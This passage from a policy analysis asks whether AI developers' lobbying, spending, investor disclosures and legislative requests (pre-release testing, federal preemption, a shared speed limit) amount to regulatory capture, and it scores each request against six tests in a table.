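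Money from leading AI developers has gone to both sides of the fight over regulation, with more of it going into fighting state rules. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge, in which large AI companies pay for regulation and small ones resist it. Leading the Future, the committee that opposed the RAISE Act's sponsor, is the largest in AI politics. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mostly from Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favors AI safeguards, and in June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's legislative proposals. Anthropic's support for rules has therefore cost it more than publishing an essay would, though $20 million is small for a company of its size.

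Companies also have to describe their risks to investors and can be liable for misleading them. Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2023 listed regulatory action and liability under new AI laws among the risks of its AI business. Before its shares went on sale in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that, based on the models it expected to build, it had reached its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Such statements deserve more trust than a speech, but lawyers list every risk they can think of in a filing. A warning that new laws might raise costs also doesn't show which laws a company wants its rivals to face. A developer's statement to investors that it couldn't sell its products without a federal statute would be more revealing.

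In the best-known research on the subject, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture policy. The experts were mostly concerned about ending up with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 named advocacy, and 10 named industry's hold on academic research. These are opinions, and 17 interviews can't establish how often such influence works. But the experts' concerns fit what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened, better than they fit an effort to entrench incumbents by burdening startups.

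In a newer analysis, Khan finds openings for the same kind of influence in OpenAI's text. The blueprint defines "safety" as protection from catastrophe, which leaves out privacy, fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. This definition is defensible because catastrophes are the worst outcome, but it is also convenient for a company with a popular product, since rules on the omitted harms would create daily compliance costs. Khan also warns that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology. Public comment and written reasons for each change would help, but the blueprint doesn't mention either.

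None of this amounts to capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress hasn't passed anything and no policy has changed. Anthropic's leaked bill comes closest to being evidence of attempted capture, because the company publicly asked for one standard and privately circulated a weaker one.

### Three requests and six tests

The developers are asking for three main things, and they come out quite differently:

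| Test | Testing with a power to block | Federal law in place of state laws | A common speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle before the request | No, although the Fable order created one two days later | Partly, with three similar state laws and others expected | Antitrust risk for an agreement, none for acting alone |
| Entry | Harder above the thresholds | Easier, for startups as well | Depends on how the law defines the frontier |
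| Small firms and challengers | Little direct evidence | Startup investors generally in favor | Some large rivals in favor, small firms unknown |
| Costly duties | Yes, since officials could stop a product | None | Yes, possibly most for the leader |
| Support for binding text | Doubtful after the leaked bill | Strong from OpenAI, inconsistent from Anthropic | No text yet |
| Entry and prices afterwards | No law yet | No law yet | No law yet |

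In its original form, the request for testing with a power to block looks like a request for a product standard. It isn't an enabling request, since Anthropic could already sell whatever it liked on June 10. The testing rule would place a real burden on the company. The Illinois fines are trivial for Anthropic, but losing its best model for 18 days is not. Rivals would bear the same burden, and open-weight developers a heavier one. The request for a fair procedure, which became urgent after June 12, is much closer to an enabling one. A fair procedure would help every American developer, including those that opposed regulation, and take nothing from any of them.

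Preemption makes it easier for new companies to enter the market, because a startup can't afford the lawyers it would need to comply with fifty states' laws. But the likely losers are members of the public whom state laws protect, and the six tests don't measure effects on them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier laws still differ on details such as which companies they cover. A narrow federal law could settle those differences, but the three-year ban on state laws about development covers much more.

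The speed limit is the hardest to classify, because it would put the same restraint on everyone but may affect the leader most. Amodei's 14-day wait is some evidence that he means it. The best evidence would be Anthropic's support for a bill whose definition of the frontier burdened Anthropic more than its competitors.

Such a bill may come soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate Democrats have said that AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with the Democrats. Developers would have to take a position on specific clauses even if the bill were vetoed.
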